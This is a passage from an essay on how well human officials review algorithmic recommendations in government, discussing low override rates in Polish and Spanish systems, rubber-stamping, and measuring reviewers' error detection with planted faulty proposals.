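The formula covers only the decisions she signs, but someone has to replace the ones she rejects. If her staff write 59 replacements and more than about 17% of them are bad, they add more bad decisions than the ten she removed. A minister who sends back a hospital's budget must therefore consider how good her ministry's own budget would be.

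The minister with the track-record order would have signed whatever the system produced, so her *d* and *f* are both zero. With the effects-only order, her chance of catching a fault depends on what kind it is. The table would show her that a remote valley is losing its only ward, but perhaps not that the system favours towns with marginal seats. The formula also assumes that people agree on which proposals are bad, but the ministry and the town may disagree.

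### Why a low rate of rejection proves little

Researchers rarely know *d* and *f*, but governments can easily record how often officials depart from a system's recommendation. Two older European systems became well known because these rates were so low. From 2014, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in less than 1% of cases. Poland abandoned the system in 2019. In Spain, the police system VioGén estimated the risk that a woman who had reported violence by her partner would suffer more. Officers could raise the estimate, but in about 95% of cases they left it unchanged.

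Such figures do not prove that the officials were rubber stamps, though critics often treat them as proof. In the table, the signer who rejects 1% of proposals does a better job than the one who rejects 5% at random. Officials will rarely depart from a system that is rarely wrong, just as a doctor who checks a reliable colleague's prescriptions will seldom change one. The statistics also count only formal recommendations, so they miss any corrections officials make to earlier drafts. Review may also lower *q* and leave little to reject, because a supplier that expects a careful reader may send fewer bad drafts.

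We can learn more from a low rate of departure if someone has independently measured the system's errors. Reviewers can't reject more bad proposals than they reject in total, so *d*, the share of bad proposals they reject, can be no higher than the rate of departure divided by *q*, the share of proposals that are bad. If one Polish profile in ten was wrong, counsellors who changed fewer than one in a hundred caught less than a tenth of the errors, even if every change was right. If only one in two hundred was wrong, they could have caught every error.

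There is still good reason to be suspicious of officials who almost always agree with a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that approving every decision separately is the strongest form of human control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Even an official with enough time may agree because the system has influenced her. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can change what a decision-maker notices and how confident she is, even though she formally keeps the power to decide. If a minister sees the system's closure list before thinking about any of the wards, her agreement is weaker evidence than if she had already drawn up a similar list herself.

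Frequent departures from a computer's recommendations would not prove that review works either. *Data Governance* describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people used case files to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial, some with a computer's risk score and some without. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. People can change a recommendation for good or bad reasons, and if they do so more often when it is right, their review makes the decisions worse.

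A field trial in child protection had a more encouraging result. *Better Together?* (2025) compared the decisions of staff who used an algorithm with those of staff working alone, and with estimates of what the algorithm would have decided by itself. Staff who used the algorithm produced smaller disparities in investigations, by race and by social background, than either alternative. This counts against Danaher's doubts about human review, at least for systems that experienced staff can overrule. The comparison is more informative than the rate at which staff depart from an algorithm's recommendations, because it shows what those departures changed.

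A ministry could measure *d* directly by slipping proposals with known faults into the pile. Airports test security staff this way, adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of harmless bags. To estimate *f*, the ministry would also need independent reviewers to check a sample of the proposals officials rejected. This works well for tax assessments, which arrive in large numbers. The health minister signs only one order a year, but it contains eighty budgets, so her staff could put a plainly bad one into a practice draft to see whether she or her advisers noticed. They would have to repeat this with different faults, since someone who spots a misplaced decimal point might still miss a formula that neglects the elderly.
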